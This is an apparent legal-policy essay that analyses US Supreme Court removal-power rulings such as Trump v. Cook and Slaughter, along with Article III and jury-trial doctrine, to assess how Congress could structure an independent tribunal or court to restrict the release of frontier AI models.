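On 20 August 2025 a housing official publicly accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of claiming two homes at once as her main residence in 2021, before she joined the board, to get better mortgage terms. Less than half an hour later Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" Five days after the accusation he wrote to tell her she was fired. The law allows the President to remove a governor only "for cause". A district judge ordered that Cook stay in office during her lawsuit, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

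Descriptions of the result differ, but each accurately describes part of the opinion. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, called the ruling narrow. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* emphasised how much the justices had left open. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) lists the constitutionality of the governors' protection among the holdings.

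The government lost on narrow grounds. Roberts held that an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. Cook got none of these. Roberts did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether it would justify dismissal, and he noted that Trump could try again to remove her.

He also left the meaning of "cause" partly open. He rejected both the government's view that any concern about a governor's fitness would do and Cook's view that the word covers only a short list of faults found in other statutes. The threshold is "substantial", and it depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Judges can check whether the President has met it, and can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. Otherwise, a President could remove someone illegally and benefit for years.

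In the broad part of the Supreme Court's opinion, Roberts responded to Thomas, who argued in dissent that the protection was unconstitutional. The government had not made that argument, but Roberts rejected it and described the majority as "upholding the constitutionality" of the Federal Reserve as it now stands. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the question was outside the case and that the answer was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, also thought the Court was deciding too much too early. A later court could decline to follow this passage by saying that the result didn't depend on it. But the passage strongly indicates the Court's view, because five justices signed it and Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that he wanted to avoid leaving the question open.

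The Supreme Court's justification is historical. In its account, the Continental Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless, so it chartered a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. Congress followed the same plan for the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and largely followed it for the Second in 1816, when the President appointed only five of the 25 directors. Hamilton believed that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin such a bank's credit. Roberts sees the Federal Reserve, created in 1913, as the successor to these banks. It sets its own budget, and commercial banks own its twelve regional branches.

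### Could an AI body claim a similar tradition?

In *Slaughter*, Roberts acknowledged that the general rule might not apply to "some functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch". The Congressional Research Service suggests that the justices may look for founding-era precedents for other officials, of the kind that protected the Federal Reserve.

Supporters of an AI body could argue that the match need not be exact. The Federal Reserve is far more powerful than the early banks, and Roberts said the central bank need not be "trapped in amber". Supporters could also borrow Hamilton's argument about suspicion. If people think a restriction is a favour to a rival developer, they will stop believing official statements about which models are dangerous.

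The argument works only as a very general claim that technical decisions should be safe from politics. That claim would have preserved the FTC's independence. It would also cover the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Sotomayor lists among the agencies that will probably lose their independence. Roberts drew a narrower principle from the early banks, that monetary policy should be free of political interference. No early Congress gave an independent body the job of keeping dangerous inventions off the market.

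Of the early bodies the justices discussed, the Mint Board of 1792 perhaps most resembles a panel of technical examiners. Its members, who included the Chief Justice, oversaw the testing of the new coins. But most of them were Cabinet secretaries, whom the President could fire, and Roberts thought the President could have removed the Chief Justice from the board as well. The board also checked the government's own coins, whereas an AI tribunal would give orders about products made by others.

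A remark by Madison is more useful to the case for a tribunal. In 1789 he said there might be strong reasons why the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose duties he thought partly judicial, should not serve at the President's pleasure. Sotomayor relied on this remark. Roberts replied that Madison's proposal gave the Comptroller a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". The remark therefore supports the idea that judging is special, but it is weak authority for protecting officials from removal.

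Congress couldn't solve the problem by giving AI deployment decisions to the Federal Reserve either. In a footnote to *Cook*, Roberts warned that the majority was not approving new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

The votes also suggest that an exception for an AI commission is unlikely. If the three *Slaughter* dissenters supported one, it would still need two more votes, most likely from Roberts and Kavanaugh, the only justices in the majority in both cases. Kavanaugh exempted the Federal Reserve because of the long history of central bank independence and the danger of economic turmoil. A new AI commission would have no such history, and its loss of independence would not raise fears of a financial panic.

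### What happens to the powers

When a court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually severs the invalid clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force. The agency keeps its powers, but the officials who use them answer to the President. The audit board kept its powers after *Free Enterprise Fund*, and in *Seila Law* seven justices agreed that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau should continue with a director whom the President could fire. The FTC still has its powers under about 80 statutes. It had two commissioners, both Republicans, when the Supreme Court ruled.

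Sotomayor objected that Congress would never have given the FTC so much power if the President could remove its commissioners at will. If the problem was that the agency had acquired too many executive powers, she wrote, the Court could have removed the excess powers and kept the commissioners' protection from removal. It had done something similar in 2021, when it fixed a defect in the appointment of patent judges by changing their powers. Roberts answered that the question of severing the FTC's powers was not before the Court in *Slaughter*, and that she could raise severance in a case where it was.

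This may be the most important point in the line of cases for an AI statute. Suppose Congress gave an independent commission clear power to stop model releases, believing that no President could misuse it. If a court later severed the commission's removal protection, the President would control a stronger version of the power that Lutnick improvised in June, with an explicit statute behind it. Gorsuch's point about vetoes also applies.

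Roberts repeats the test of whether Congress would have preferred no agency at all to one whose members the President can fire at will. Congress could answer that in the statute by making the power to restrict models lapse if courts strike down the members' protection from removal. But a developer under an order would then have a strong reason to challenge the protection, because winning would cancel the order and leave the public with no safeguard. A milder clause might let restrictions continue but make each one expire within weeks unless a court approved it.

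### The rule applied to an ordinary commission

An AI commission could have five expert members with staggered seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, whom the President could remove only for neglect of duty or similar faults. It would use the FTC's three powers to set danger thresholds by rule, order developers to hold back models that cross them, and sue those who disobey. Roberts said the FTC was "not a close case", and this commission wouldn't be one either.

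After severance, the statute's other features would remain but have less effect. A President could get around the party-balance rule by firing every member from the other party and leaving the seats empty, as Trump did at the FTC. Without removal protection, as Roberts explained in *Cook*, the end date of a term limits how long an official can serve but doesn't guarantee service until then. Members also would not be entitled to the notice and hearing that Cook won, because that right requires both a fixed term and protection from dismissal.

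Taking away some of the commission's powers would help only if Congress took away nearly all of them. Even if the commission couldn't make rules or bring lawsuits, it could still order a developer to withhold a model, and Roberts counted in-house decisions as executive in their own right. To be safe under what remains of *Humphrey's*, the commission would have to give up making binding decisions. It could test models, hold hearings and report to Congress, but a developer could release a model despite a damning report.

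Split enforcement is a better prospect, because the tribunal, unlike the FTC, would not decide cases it had brought itself. That difference may not be enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2025 the justices blocked the return of two dismissed officials because the government was likely to show that their agencies used "considerable executive power". One of those agencies was the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly decides disputes about federal employment. But that order was temporary, and a year later Roberts expressly left the question of the Tax Court's judges undecided. To protect its members from removal, the tribunal will therefore have to resemble the Tax Court much more than the FTC.

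## Could the tribunal be a specialised court whose judges lack life tenure?

In *Slaughter*, Roberts left open the position of non-Article III courts, saying that job protection for their judges poses a "different set of questions" from protection for FTC commissioners. Members of a tribunal built as such a court might therefore be protected from removal by the President, as members of an ordinary commission no longer can be. That protection would be more likely to survive if the court reviewed restrictions imposed by executive officials than if it decided for itself which models developers may release.

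The opening is narrower than it looks. Roberts took the quoted phrase from the oral argument. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Justices Say an FTC Ruling for Trump Could Hit Tax Court* describes Justice Sotomayor telling Solicitor General John Sauer that his logic would also let the President remove Tax Court judges. Sauer replied that the administration hadn't challenged their protection in this case, and Sotomayor answered, "Not yet."

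### The Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims

Both courts hear complaints against the government. The Tax Court hears taxpayers who dispute a demand from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *Battat v. Comm'r* (2017), it traced its history to the Board of Tax Appeals, which Congress created in 1924 so that people could challenge a demand before paying it. The Court of Federal Claims hears people who say the government owes them money, for instance under a contract or for land it took. It also hears bid protests, in which a company that failed to win a federal contract challenges the award.

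| | Tax Court | Court of Federal Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 19 judges with 15-year terms. The President can remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a chance for a public hearing | 16 judges with 15-year terms. Only the judges of a higher court, the Federal Circuit, can remove one, for reasons such as misconduct or disability |
| Technical competence | Judges hear only tax cases and are mostly tax lawyers | Judges hear many kinds of claim. Special masters handle vaccine injuries |
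| Transparency | Public trials and opinions, with protection for trade secrets | Public opinions, with sealed filings where needed |
| Judicial review | Regional appeals courts, which decide legal questions afresh but accept findings of fact unless clearly wrong | The Federal Circuit, on similar terms |

Judges on both courts can seek another term, and a judge who wants one has a reason not to displease the President. Congress reduced this pressure by letting judges retire on full salary if they finish a term and offer to serve another but the President does not reappoint them. An AI tribunal could copy this cheaply because it would have few members.

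Neither court's judges need any scientific training. The Court of Federal Claims partly makes up for this in vaccine cases by appointing special masters, who serve four-year terms and work on the medical evidence. The judges can review their decisions. Judges in an AI tribunal could appoint technical examiners in the same way, and Congress could also reserve some of the seats for people who have built or tested models.

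The Tax Court is a poor guide to when a restriction should take effect. The IRS generally can't collect a disputed tax while the court considers the case, unless it decides that waiting would put the money at risk. Waiting works for tax because the government can collect later, with interest, but it wouldn't work for a model that helps people break into computer systems, especially if anyone can download the weights, since nobody can recall the copies. So an AI tribunal would probably have to let a restriction take effect at once and hear the developer's case soon afterwards.

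Bid protests are a closer match. The Court of Federal Claims can order an agency to hold off on a contract, and Congress has told its judges to consider both national security and the need for speed. This shows that a court without life-tenured judges can stop an executive decision in a sensitive field. But bid protests usually take a few months, while Lutnick's order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

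### Whose power do these judges use?

Anyone defending protected judges outside Article III has to explain what kind of power they use, and every available answer causes trouble.

The judges of such a court might be exercising executive power, as Roberts said of the FTC's in-house adjudication. He pointed to an agency's ability to "unilaterally issue final decisions", and Tax Court judges also issue final decisions, subject to appeal. In her dissent, Sotomayor called the possible exemption for these courts "welcome news" but asked what could justify it. She argued that the majority couldn't say the judges use judicial power, because the justices have insisted that adjudication by executive agencies must be an exercise of executive power.

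*Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991) offers some support for the alternative view that such a court exercises judicial power. The chief judge of the Tax Court had appointed a special trial judge to help with complex tax-shelter cases, and the taxpayers who lost argued that the appointment was invalid. Under the Constitution, Congress may let only the President, "Courts of Law" or heads of departments appoint inferior officers. All nine justices upheld the appointment, but they split five to four on the reason. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the five, said the Tax Court is a court of law that "exercises a portion of the judicial power of the United States". This reasoning protects Tax Court judges from the President, but it raises the question of why they may decide cases at all, since Article III gives judicial power to judges with life tenure.

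Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for himself and three other justices, thought that only Article III courts are courts of law. In his view the Tax Court is a department of the executive branch, and its chief judge could make the appointment as the department's head. He denied that deciding cases is inherently judicial, since officials throughout the government do it. His reasoning lost by one vote in 1991, but it is closer than Blackmun's to Roberts's account of the FTC.

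The federal appeals court in Washington also concluded that the Tax Court's power is executive, in *Kuretski v. Commissioner* (2014). A couple who owed taxes and penalties argued that the President shouldn't be able to remove a Tax Court judge even for a good reason, because one branch of government can't dismiss the judges of another. The appeals court answered that the judges belong to the executive branch. Congress responded in 2015 by declaring that the Tax Court is "not an agency of, and shall be independent of, the executive branch". The Tax Court nevertheless rejected another challenge to the President's removal power in *Battat*.

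The 2015 declaration is good evidence of what Congress wanted, but Congress can't change the constitutional nature of a power by relabelling the body that uses it. In *Kuretski*, the appeals court called the judges' power executive to explain why the President may remove them for cause. If that reasoning is right, a later President could argue under *Slaughter* for removing them without cause.

The Court of Federal Claims is a more extreme case because the President can't remove its judges at all. If they use executive power, that arrangement would have been doubtful even under the looser tests the Supreme Court applied before *Slaughter*. The arrangement makes sense only if their work lies outside the executive branch.

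### Traditions outside the executive branch

Roberts's opinion leaves room for such work if it has a long enough history outside the executive branch, as deciding claims against the government does. In the early Republic, people petitioned Congress for money they thought the government owed them, and members voted on their claims. Congress created the Court of Claims in 1855 to take over some of that work, and at first the judges reported back to Congress. The Tax Court's history is weaker, since Treasury officials have determined tax debts from the beginning.

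Roberts gives another example in a footnote. Sotomayor had cited *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that the President couldn't remove William Marbury, a justice of the peace with a five-year term. Roberts replied that Marbury's office was in the District of Columbia, and that Congress may protect the District's judges from the President because they use the District's judicial power, just as judges in US territories use the power of the territories. So Roberts doesn't regard every federally created judge without life tenure as the President's subordinate. But the exception depends on the judges acting for a local government, and a tribunal hearing disputes about a model sold nationwide would not be acting for one.

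The precedent closest to the tribunal's purpose is *Wiener v. United States* (1958). Congress had set up the War Claims Commission to compensate people the enemy had imprisoned or interned in the Second World War. President Dwight Eisenhower fired one of its three members, Myron Wiener, because he wanted people of his own choosing. The statute didn't mention removal, but the justices unanimously inferred that Congress had not meant the President to have that power. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that since the President couldn't tell the commissioners how to decide a claim, Congress wouldn't have wanted to leave "the Damocles' sword of removal" hanging over them.

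Frankfurter's reasoning applies to any judge, but *Wiener* has lost much of its authority. It relied on *Humphrey's*, and Roberts noted that *Wiener*'s constitutional analysis took up only "one brisk paragraph", though he didn't overrule the case. The commission in *Wiener* also awarded money, whereas the tribunal would deal with orders that stop companies from selling products.

One might reconcile these cases with *Slaughter* by asking whether the power is used against private parties or against the government. Roberts's test was whether an agency carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", as the FTC does. In the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims, the private party brings the case and the government has to answer. On this view, the judges check how other officials have executed the law. The distinction is attractive, but no justice has adopted it, and it is blurry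 in tax cases, where the taxpayer files only because the IRS has already demanded money.

### Cases decided since June

No court appears to have ruled since *Slaughter* on job protection for judges of the Tax Court or the Court of Federal Claims. The signs for other adjudicators are mostly bad. Mealey's *U.S. High Court Denies Petition By MSPB Member Seeking Removal Review* (2026) reports that on 30 June the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal by a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), whom Trump had fired in February 2025. The refusal sets no precedent, but it left in place a December 2025 appeals court ruling that the President could remove her.

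According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Harris v. Bessent*, the court reasoned in that ruling that the MSPB had far more power than the War Claims Commission because it could issue final decisions on its own, had wide jurisdiction and could choose from a wide range of remedies. A tribunal would look less like the MSPB if it heard only one kind of case and could only uphold, narrow or set aside an order.

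Another case concerns two immigration judges, Jackler and Jaroch, whom the Justice Department fired. The MSPB upheld the dismissals in March 2026, ruling that immigration judges are inferior officers whom the government may dismiss at will. Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026) reported in June that all the judges of the Federal Circuit would hear their appeal. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026) reported in August that the hearing was still expected in the fall. A victory for the government wouldn't necessarily hurt an AI tribunal, since immigration judges work inside the department that argues for deportation, whereas the Tax Court is separate from the IRS.

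A ruling on the Tax Court could take a long time, because most litigants struggle to show that the removal clause affected them. The Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, refused to consider a taxpayer's challenge to the clause because she hadn't alleged that it harmed her. A developer that lost before an AI tribunal might meet the same obstacle. The question is more likely to reach the Supreme Court after a President fires a judge.

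### Is permission to release a model a public right?

Article III poses a constitutional problem in addition to removal. It generally reserves disputes over private rights for life-tenured judges, so the cases before a tribunal outside Article III must qualify as matters of public rights.

*Crowell v. Benson* (1932) gave this distinction its modern form. A federal official had awarded compensation to an injured worker, Joe Knudsen, whose alleged employer denied having employed him. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes classed the dispute as one of private rights because it was about one person's liability to another. The justices still let the official find most of the facts, provided that a court could correct errors of law. The court also had to be able to decide for itself whether Knudsen was an employee, because the official's authority depended on it.

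Roberts applied the rule for private rights strictly in *Stern v. Marshall* (2011). A bankruptcy judge, who had a 14-year term, had awarded Vickie Lynn Marshall damages for her stepson's interference with a gift she expected from her late husband. Roberts held that only an Article III court could give a final judgment on an ordinary state-law claim of this kind. On that reasoning, an AI tribunal that ruled on deployment couldn't also award damages to people harmed by a model.

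In *Oil States v. Greene's Energy* (2018), by contrast, the justices held, seven to two, that the Patent Office could cancel a patent without a court or a jury. Justice Thomas reasoned that a patent is a franchise, a special privilege that the government grants and may reconsider. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, argued in dissent that an issued patent is the inventor's property, which only a court can take away.

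If Congress made it a crime to release a frontier model without a licence, the licence would be similar to a patent, because the government would be granting or withholding a privilege it had created. But Anthropic didn't need a licence to sell Fable 5 inside the United States. An order taking the model off the market restricts what a company does with its own property, which sounds more like a private right. Anyone who agreed with the dissent in *Oil States* would find the case for life-tenured judges stronger here than it was for patents.

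The tribunal's supporters have two replies. The first is that some restrictions fall within categories the justices have long accepted. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists these as revenue collection, foreign commerce, immigration, tribal relations, public lands, public benefits and patents. Lutnick's order concerned foreign access, and the justices have given officials wide freedom over foreign trade. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), they upheld a law that barred imports of tea that expert examiners judged inferior, because nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. This history strengthens the supporters' case on export restrictions but not on a purely domestic ban.

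The other reply is that Congress may create new regulatory duties and let an agency decide cases under them. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Atlas Roofing* (1977), when it allowed a federal commission to fine employers for workplace safety violations without a jury. It has since read that decision narrowly, as covering technical rules that don't resemble any claim under judge-made common law. A rule against releasing a model that can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack without specified safeguards fits this description. A general ban on "unreasonably dangerous" models is closer to common-law claims such as negligence or public nuisance. The detailed standard that was missing in June would therefore also make the tribunal's jurisdiction easier to defend.

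### Would a fine need a jury?

A deployment restriction probably wouldn't require a jury trial. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of suits that English courts of law once heard. Courts of equity sat without juries and mostly gave orders such as injunctions, and telling a developer to withhold a model until a filter works is much like an injunction.

Fines are different, because in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the SEC couldn't use its own hearings to impose civil penalties for securities fraud. The Court relied mainly on the remedy. A civil penalty punishes wrongdoing instead of restoring what someone lost, and imposing monetary punishment was a job for courts of law. The Court also gave weight to the close resemblance between securities fraud and fraud at common law. It rejected the SEC's appeal to public rights, warning that this exception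 "has no textual basis in the Constitution". Fines for releasing a model that failed a technical test might still come under *Atlas Roofing*, but a fine for misleading the government about the test results closely resembles the penalties in *Jarkesy*.

On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court limited *Jarkesy* in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. Roberts, writing for eight justices, held that the FCC didn't need a jury because its orders don't oblige anyone to pay. If a company refuses, the Justice Department may sue within five years, and a jury then decides the whole case afresh. Meanwhile, the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid penalty against it. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties immediately,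 for example by garnishing wages.

Congress could copy this arrangement for AI, so that the tribunal would assess a fine and a developer that disagreed would wait for the government to sue. That would make the tribunal less independent, because the Justice Department answers to the President and could decline to sue a company he favours. The Congressional Research Service describes another option, in which a company facing a penalty chooses between the agency's hearing and a jury trial in federal court. Some developers might prefer the hearing because it is faster or because they expect experts to understand their evidence better.

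The method in *AT&T* works for fines because payment can be delayed until after a trial. It would be nearly useless for an urgent restriction, since a developer that didn't have to comply until then could release the model in the meantime.

In December 2025 the Tax Court ruled that Riddle Aggregates, a partnership fighting tax penalties, had no right to a jury despite *Jarkesy*, because the Seventh Amendment doesn't apply to suits against the government (Bloomberg Tax, *IRS Defeats Bid to Block Tax Penalties Over Lack of Jury Trial*, 2025). Congress might try to extend this reasoning to AI fines by requiring developers to sue first, but that probably wouldn't work. Revenue collection has a long history as a matter of public rights, and fining AI companies has none. Judges who asked in *AT&T* whether an order really compelled payment would also be unlikely to care which side filed first.

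### Reviewing restrictions or granting releases

Congress could set up a specialised AI court as either a review court or an approval court. A review court would hear developers' requests to set aside restrictions that the Commerce Secretary or another official had placed on their models. With an approval court, developers would need the judges' permission before releasing a model.

The approval court would be hard to defend under *Slaughter*, because its judges would decide whether private companies may sell each model, with no earlier executive decision to review. In *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), which considers what can survive the ruling, New York University law professor Samuel Estreicher says he thinks merger approvals need the consent of the President or someone acting for him. Approving models is closely similar,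 and calling the licensing officials judges would probably not remove the need for that consent.

The review court fits Estreicher's conditions much better. He believes Congress can still protect bodies that only decide cases, as long as they don't make general rules, can't impose binding penalties and need a court to enforce their orders. A review court's rulings would seldom need enforcement. If the court upheld a restriction, it would remain the Secretary's order, and the Justice Department could go to an ordinary federal court if the developer disobeyed. If the court rejected the restriction, the government would be the losing party. Developers would also be suing the government over its own conduct, which looks more like a public-rights dispute than a government case against a company does.

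Estreicher's view deserves some caution because he filed a brief on Slaughter's side, and in his essay he proposes what the law should allow as much as he predicts what the justices will accept. He calls it essential that a President be able to appoint a majority from his own party by the midterm elections of his first term. The Tax Court's fifteen-year terms wouldn't guarantee that, and shorter ones would let each administration remake the tribunal within two years.

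He considers an advisory body the safest choice legally because its opinions would bind nobody, but he expects it to be less independent and to struggle to attract good people. He also discusses having department heads or courts appoint adjudicators as inferior officers, whom Congress may have more freedom to protect. That would suit the tribunal's technical examiners better than its judges. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court required that a principal officer be able to review the decisions of patent judges, who were inferior officers. If the Commerce Secretary had that power over the tribunal, the Secretary would make the final decision on a challenge to the Secretary's own order.

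Supporters of the unitary executive can still object that a review court would let officials the President can't dismiss overrule one he can, possibly on a matter of national security. But an Article III court could set the same order aside, and that kind of review is widely accepted as constitutional. The objection is strongest if the judges make policy, so Congress should leave the choice of danger thresholds to the Secretary and have the judges decide only whether the evidence shows that a model crossed them. Workplace safety law already works roughly like this. In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court held that when the Labor Secretary and the independent commission offer reasonable but conflicting readings of an ambiguous safety rule, courts should defer to the Secretary's.

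If Congress wants to require approval before any frontier model is released, it could have an official whom the President can dismiss decide applications, and let developers appeal refusals to the tribunal. Congress would then need to set a deadline for decisions, because without one the official could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never answering the application, which would leave the judges no order to review.

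## Could life-tenured federal judges make the decision?

Using Article III judges would avoid the removal problem. Congress can remove them only by impeachment and can't cut their pay while they serve. *Slaughter* doesn't affect their tenure, because they use judicial power and not the President's. But the Constitution limits them to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies", so Congress could let them rule on a dispute about a model but couldn't put them in charge of licensing models.

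### The limits on judges' work

In 1792, Congress asked the federal courts to set pensions for disabled veterans of the Revolutionary War and let the Secretary of War review the results. As the Supreme Court recounts in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), judges in three circuits concluded that a federal court couldn't do this. A ruling that a Cabinet secretary can change is only advice, and federal courts don't give advisory opinions. The same rule would bar an AI statute that let the President set aside a court's decision about a model on national security grounds. He could still appeal or ask Congress to change the law.

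In *Keller v. Potomac Electric Power Company* (1923), the Supreme Court limited the power Congress can give federal judges. A commission in Washington, D.C., had valued the power company, and the valuation would affect what the company could charge. The company could ask the District's courts to change the valuation, and the commission could ask them for advice while it was still working. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that judges who make the order the commission should have made are legislating, because they are writing rules for the future. A judge's own job is to apply existing law to present or past facts. Congress could give the District's courts this extra work because it governs the District much as a state legislature governs a state, but it couldn't give that work to the Supreme Court or ordinary federal courts.

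The justices applied the same reasoning to licences in *Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric* (1930). General Electric ran a radio station in Schenectady, New York, and the Commission would renew its licence only for much shorter hours. An appeals court in Washington decided that the old terms served the public better and ordered the Commission to grant them. Because Congress had allowed the appeals court to enter whatever judgment seemed just, the Supreme Court considered it "a superior and revising agency". The Supreme Court refused to review the decision because it could take no part in administrative work.

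Congress repaired the statute in July 1930 by confining the appeals court to questions of law and making the Commission's factual findings final if substantial evidence supported them. The Supreme Court accepted this version in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Bros.* (1933), a case in which the Commission had taken a frequency from two Chicago stations and given it to one in Gary, Indiana. Judges could no longer decide which station deserved the frequency, only whether the Commission had stayed within its powers and had evidence for what it did.

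Whether federal judges could make AI deployment decisions therefore depends heavily on how Congress words the question. If the law asks whether releasing a model would serve the public interest, that is close to what the appeals court asked about General Electric's station. A judge could instead decide whether the government has proved that the model can carry out a specified attack and that the developer lacks a specified safeguard.

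Judges also normally need two opposing parties, but it is less clear how strict this requirement is. *Article III Judicial Power, the Adverse-Party Requirement, and Non-Contentious Jurisdiction* (Pfander and Birk, 2015) lists the uncontested work that Congress has given federal courts since the 1790s, including naturalisation petitions, warrants and parts of bankruptcy. It argues that Article III includes a power, with roots in Roman law, to rule on a claim of right that nobody opposes. In *Tutun v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court justified naturalisation proceedings more narrowly, on the ground that the government is "always a possible adverse party".

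On either view, a developer might be able to ask a judge to certify that its model meets a legal test, as an immigrant could ask for citizenship. So the lack of an opponent wouldn't necessarily rule out a court that approved each release. But the comparison works only if a developer that meets the test is entitled to approval, and no published federal test for frontier models is precise enough to create that entitlement.

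### Odd jobs that judges have been allowed

*Mistretta* at first seems to offer a way around these limits. In 1984 Congress created the Sentencing Commission within the judicial branch to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes, and required at least three of its members to be federal judges. The justices upheld the arrangement, reasoning that judges on the Commission were using administrative power that came with their appointment to it, and that the Constitution "merely forbids them to wear both hats at the same time".

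The constitutional case for an AI commission with judges on it would be much weaker than the case for the Sentencing Commission. The justices approved the Sentencing Commission largely because judges had always done the sentencing. They also stressed that the guidelines don't regulate how the public behaves, whereas an AI commission would tell companies what they may sell. Members of the Sentencing Commission had for-cause protection, which the justices likened to the FTC's under *Humphrey's Executor*, but after *Slaughter* that comparison no longer supports the protection. If the President dismissed a judge from an AI commission, the judge would return to the courtroom on full salary but have no say over AI.

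The justices in *Mistretta* also warned that the political branches may not borrow the courts' reputation for neutrality "to cloak their work". Krotoszynski, a legal scholar, thinks the justices still badly underestimated how much it damages the courts when judges serve on commissions. That concern is stronger for a commission that decides whether one company's product stays on sale.

*Morrison v. Olson*, the independent counsel case, is more useful. It concerned both the counsel's job protection and the Special Division, a panel of three life-tenured judges who appointed the counsel. The Supreme Court let the judges choose the counsel and define the scope of the investigation, as long as it related to the facts that had prompted the request. The judges could also extend deadlines, award lawyers' fees and decide whether to publish the counsel's final report, but they couldn't supervise the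 investigation. The justices were uneasy even about the panel's power to close the counsel's office, so they read it as applying only when the counsel's work was essentially finished. They also rebuked the panel for issuing orders that Congress hadn't authorised, such as one apparently exempting a counsel from conflict-of-interest laws.

This suggests that judges hearing AI cases could appoint technical experts, set deadlines and decide which parts of a test report the public may read. They should not run a developer's safety testing month after month, because that is the monitoring work that troubled the justices in 1988. An executive office could do it instead.

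### The court-order design

In the *General Electric* case, the justices explained why tax disputes, unlike radio licences, count as real cases. The government and the taxpayer are both before the court, they disagree about what one owes the other, and the decision binds them. An AI statute can meet these conditions if the government has to ask a court for an order against a particular model and the developer can oppose it.

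The closest precedent is *United Steelworkers v. United States* (1959), which arose from that year's steel strike. Under a 1947 labour law, the President could direct the Attorney General to seek an injunction against a strike that would "imperil the national health or safety". The steelworkers' union objected that Congress had set no standard of lawful conduct for unions or employers, so judges were being asked to make policy. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had recognised a public right to uninterrupted production in vital industries and had allowed the government to enforce it in court. Judges found the facts and issued an ordinary injunction, and no agency could revise their decision.

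This precedent supports letting judges decide, because whether a strike "will imperil" national safety is partly a prediction. But the harm in 1959 had already begun. Officials swore that space projects were running up to seven weeks late and that each further day of the strike would delay missile projects by a day. For an unreleased model, the judge would have to rely on laboratory tests and a theory about what attackers would do.

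In an AI version, Congress would set the standard or tell the Commerce Secretary to set danger thresholds by rule. Developers would notify the government before releasing a model above some capability level and then wait a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. If the Secretary thought the model crossed a threshold, the government would file a case with its evidence. A judge would hear both sides and grant, narrow or refuse the order. Any order would expire after a few months unless the government proved its case again. Companies planning large mergers already notify the government and wait, and officials who want to stop a deal generally have to persuade a court.

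Under an approval system, a model stays off the market until a judge approves it, even if no one thinks it is dangerous. Under the court-order design, the developer can release the model when the waiting period ends if no official challenges it, so judges see only the few releases that officials contest. The government also has the burden of proving danger, so the developer doesn't have to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, which nobody knows how to do convincingly.

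The design also fits *Slaughter*, in which the Supreme Court wrote that the "discretionary power to seek judicial relief" lies at the core of executive authority. An official whom the President can dismiss would keep that power, and a life-tenured judge would decide whether the official was right. This would also be the easiest way to satisfy Senator Ted Cruz's call for "independent judges."

### What the government would give up

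Lutnick needed only a letter in June. Under this design, he would have had to present sworn evidence, which Anthropic's lawyers could have challenged, and persuade a judge before any order bound the company. People who think the June order was careless will see these requirements as a benefit, but they are a real drawback when the government is right and the danger is immediate.

Courts can be extremely slow, but they handle emergency injunctions faster. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles, and Lawfare reports that the case has passed 1,300 docket entries without nearing a resolution. That case is a dispute over money with huge demands for documents. In 1959, by contrast, the government sought an injunction on 20 October and got it the next day. The appeals court ruled on 27 October and the Supreme Court on 7 November, 18 days after filing. The June order lasted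 the same length of time.

But the strike continued throughout those 18 days because the higher courts suspended the injunction while they considered it. A similar suspension in an AI case would leave the model on sale, and if the developer had published the weights, the government would gain very little by winning the appeal. Congress would therefore have to specify that a judge's order stays in force during an appeal unless the higher court finds the developer likely to win. Federal judges can also issue an order preserving the current situation for up to 14 days, before hearing the other side if necessary. That would cover most emergencies if the government learned of the release in time, so the design needs the notice period.

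The government would also lose control over the terms. Lutnick could change the list of organisations approved to use Mythos 5 whenever he liked, but an official would have to ask the judge to tighten a court order. And developers would have less reason to accept informal requests if refusing meant only that officials had to go to court.

Independent judges might still defer to the executive. The steelworkers' union proposed reopening just enough mills to supply defence, which used only about 1% of the country's steel. The justices found that the statute didn't require this. Justices Felix Frankfurter and John Harlan added that judges shouldn't question the competence of Cabinet officers who give sworn opinions, and that the President's judgment deserved weight but wasn't binding. If judges in AI cases took the same approach, the Commerce Secretary would nearly always win. Congress could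 reduce this risk by requiring judges to issue the narrowest order that deals with the proven danger and to weigh the technical evidence themselves.

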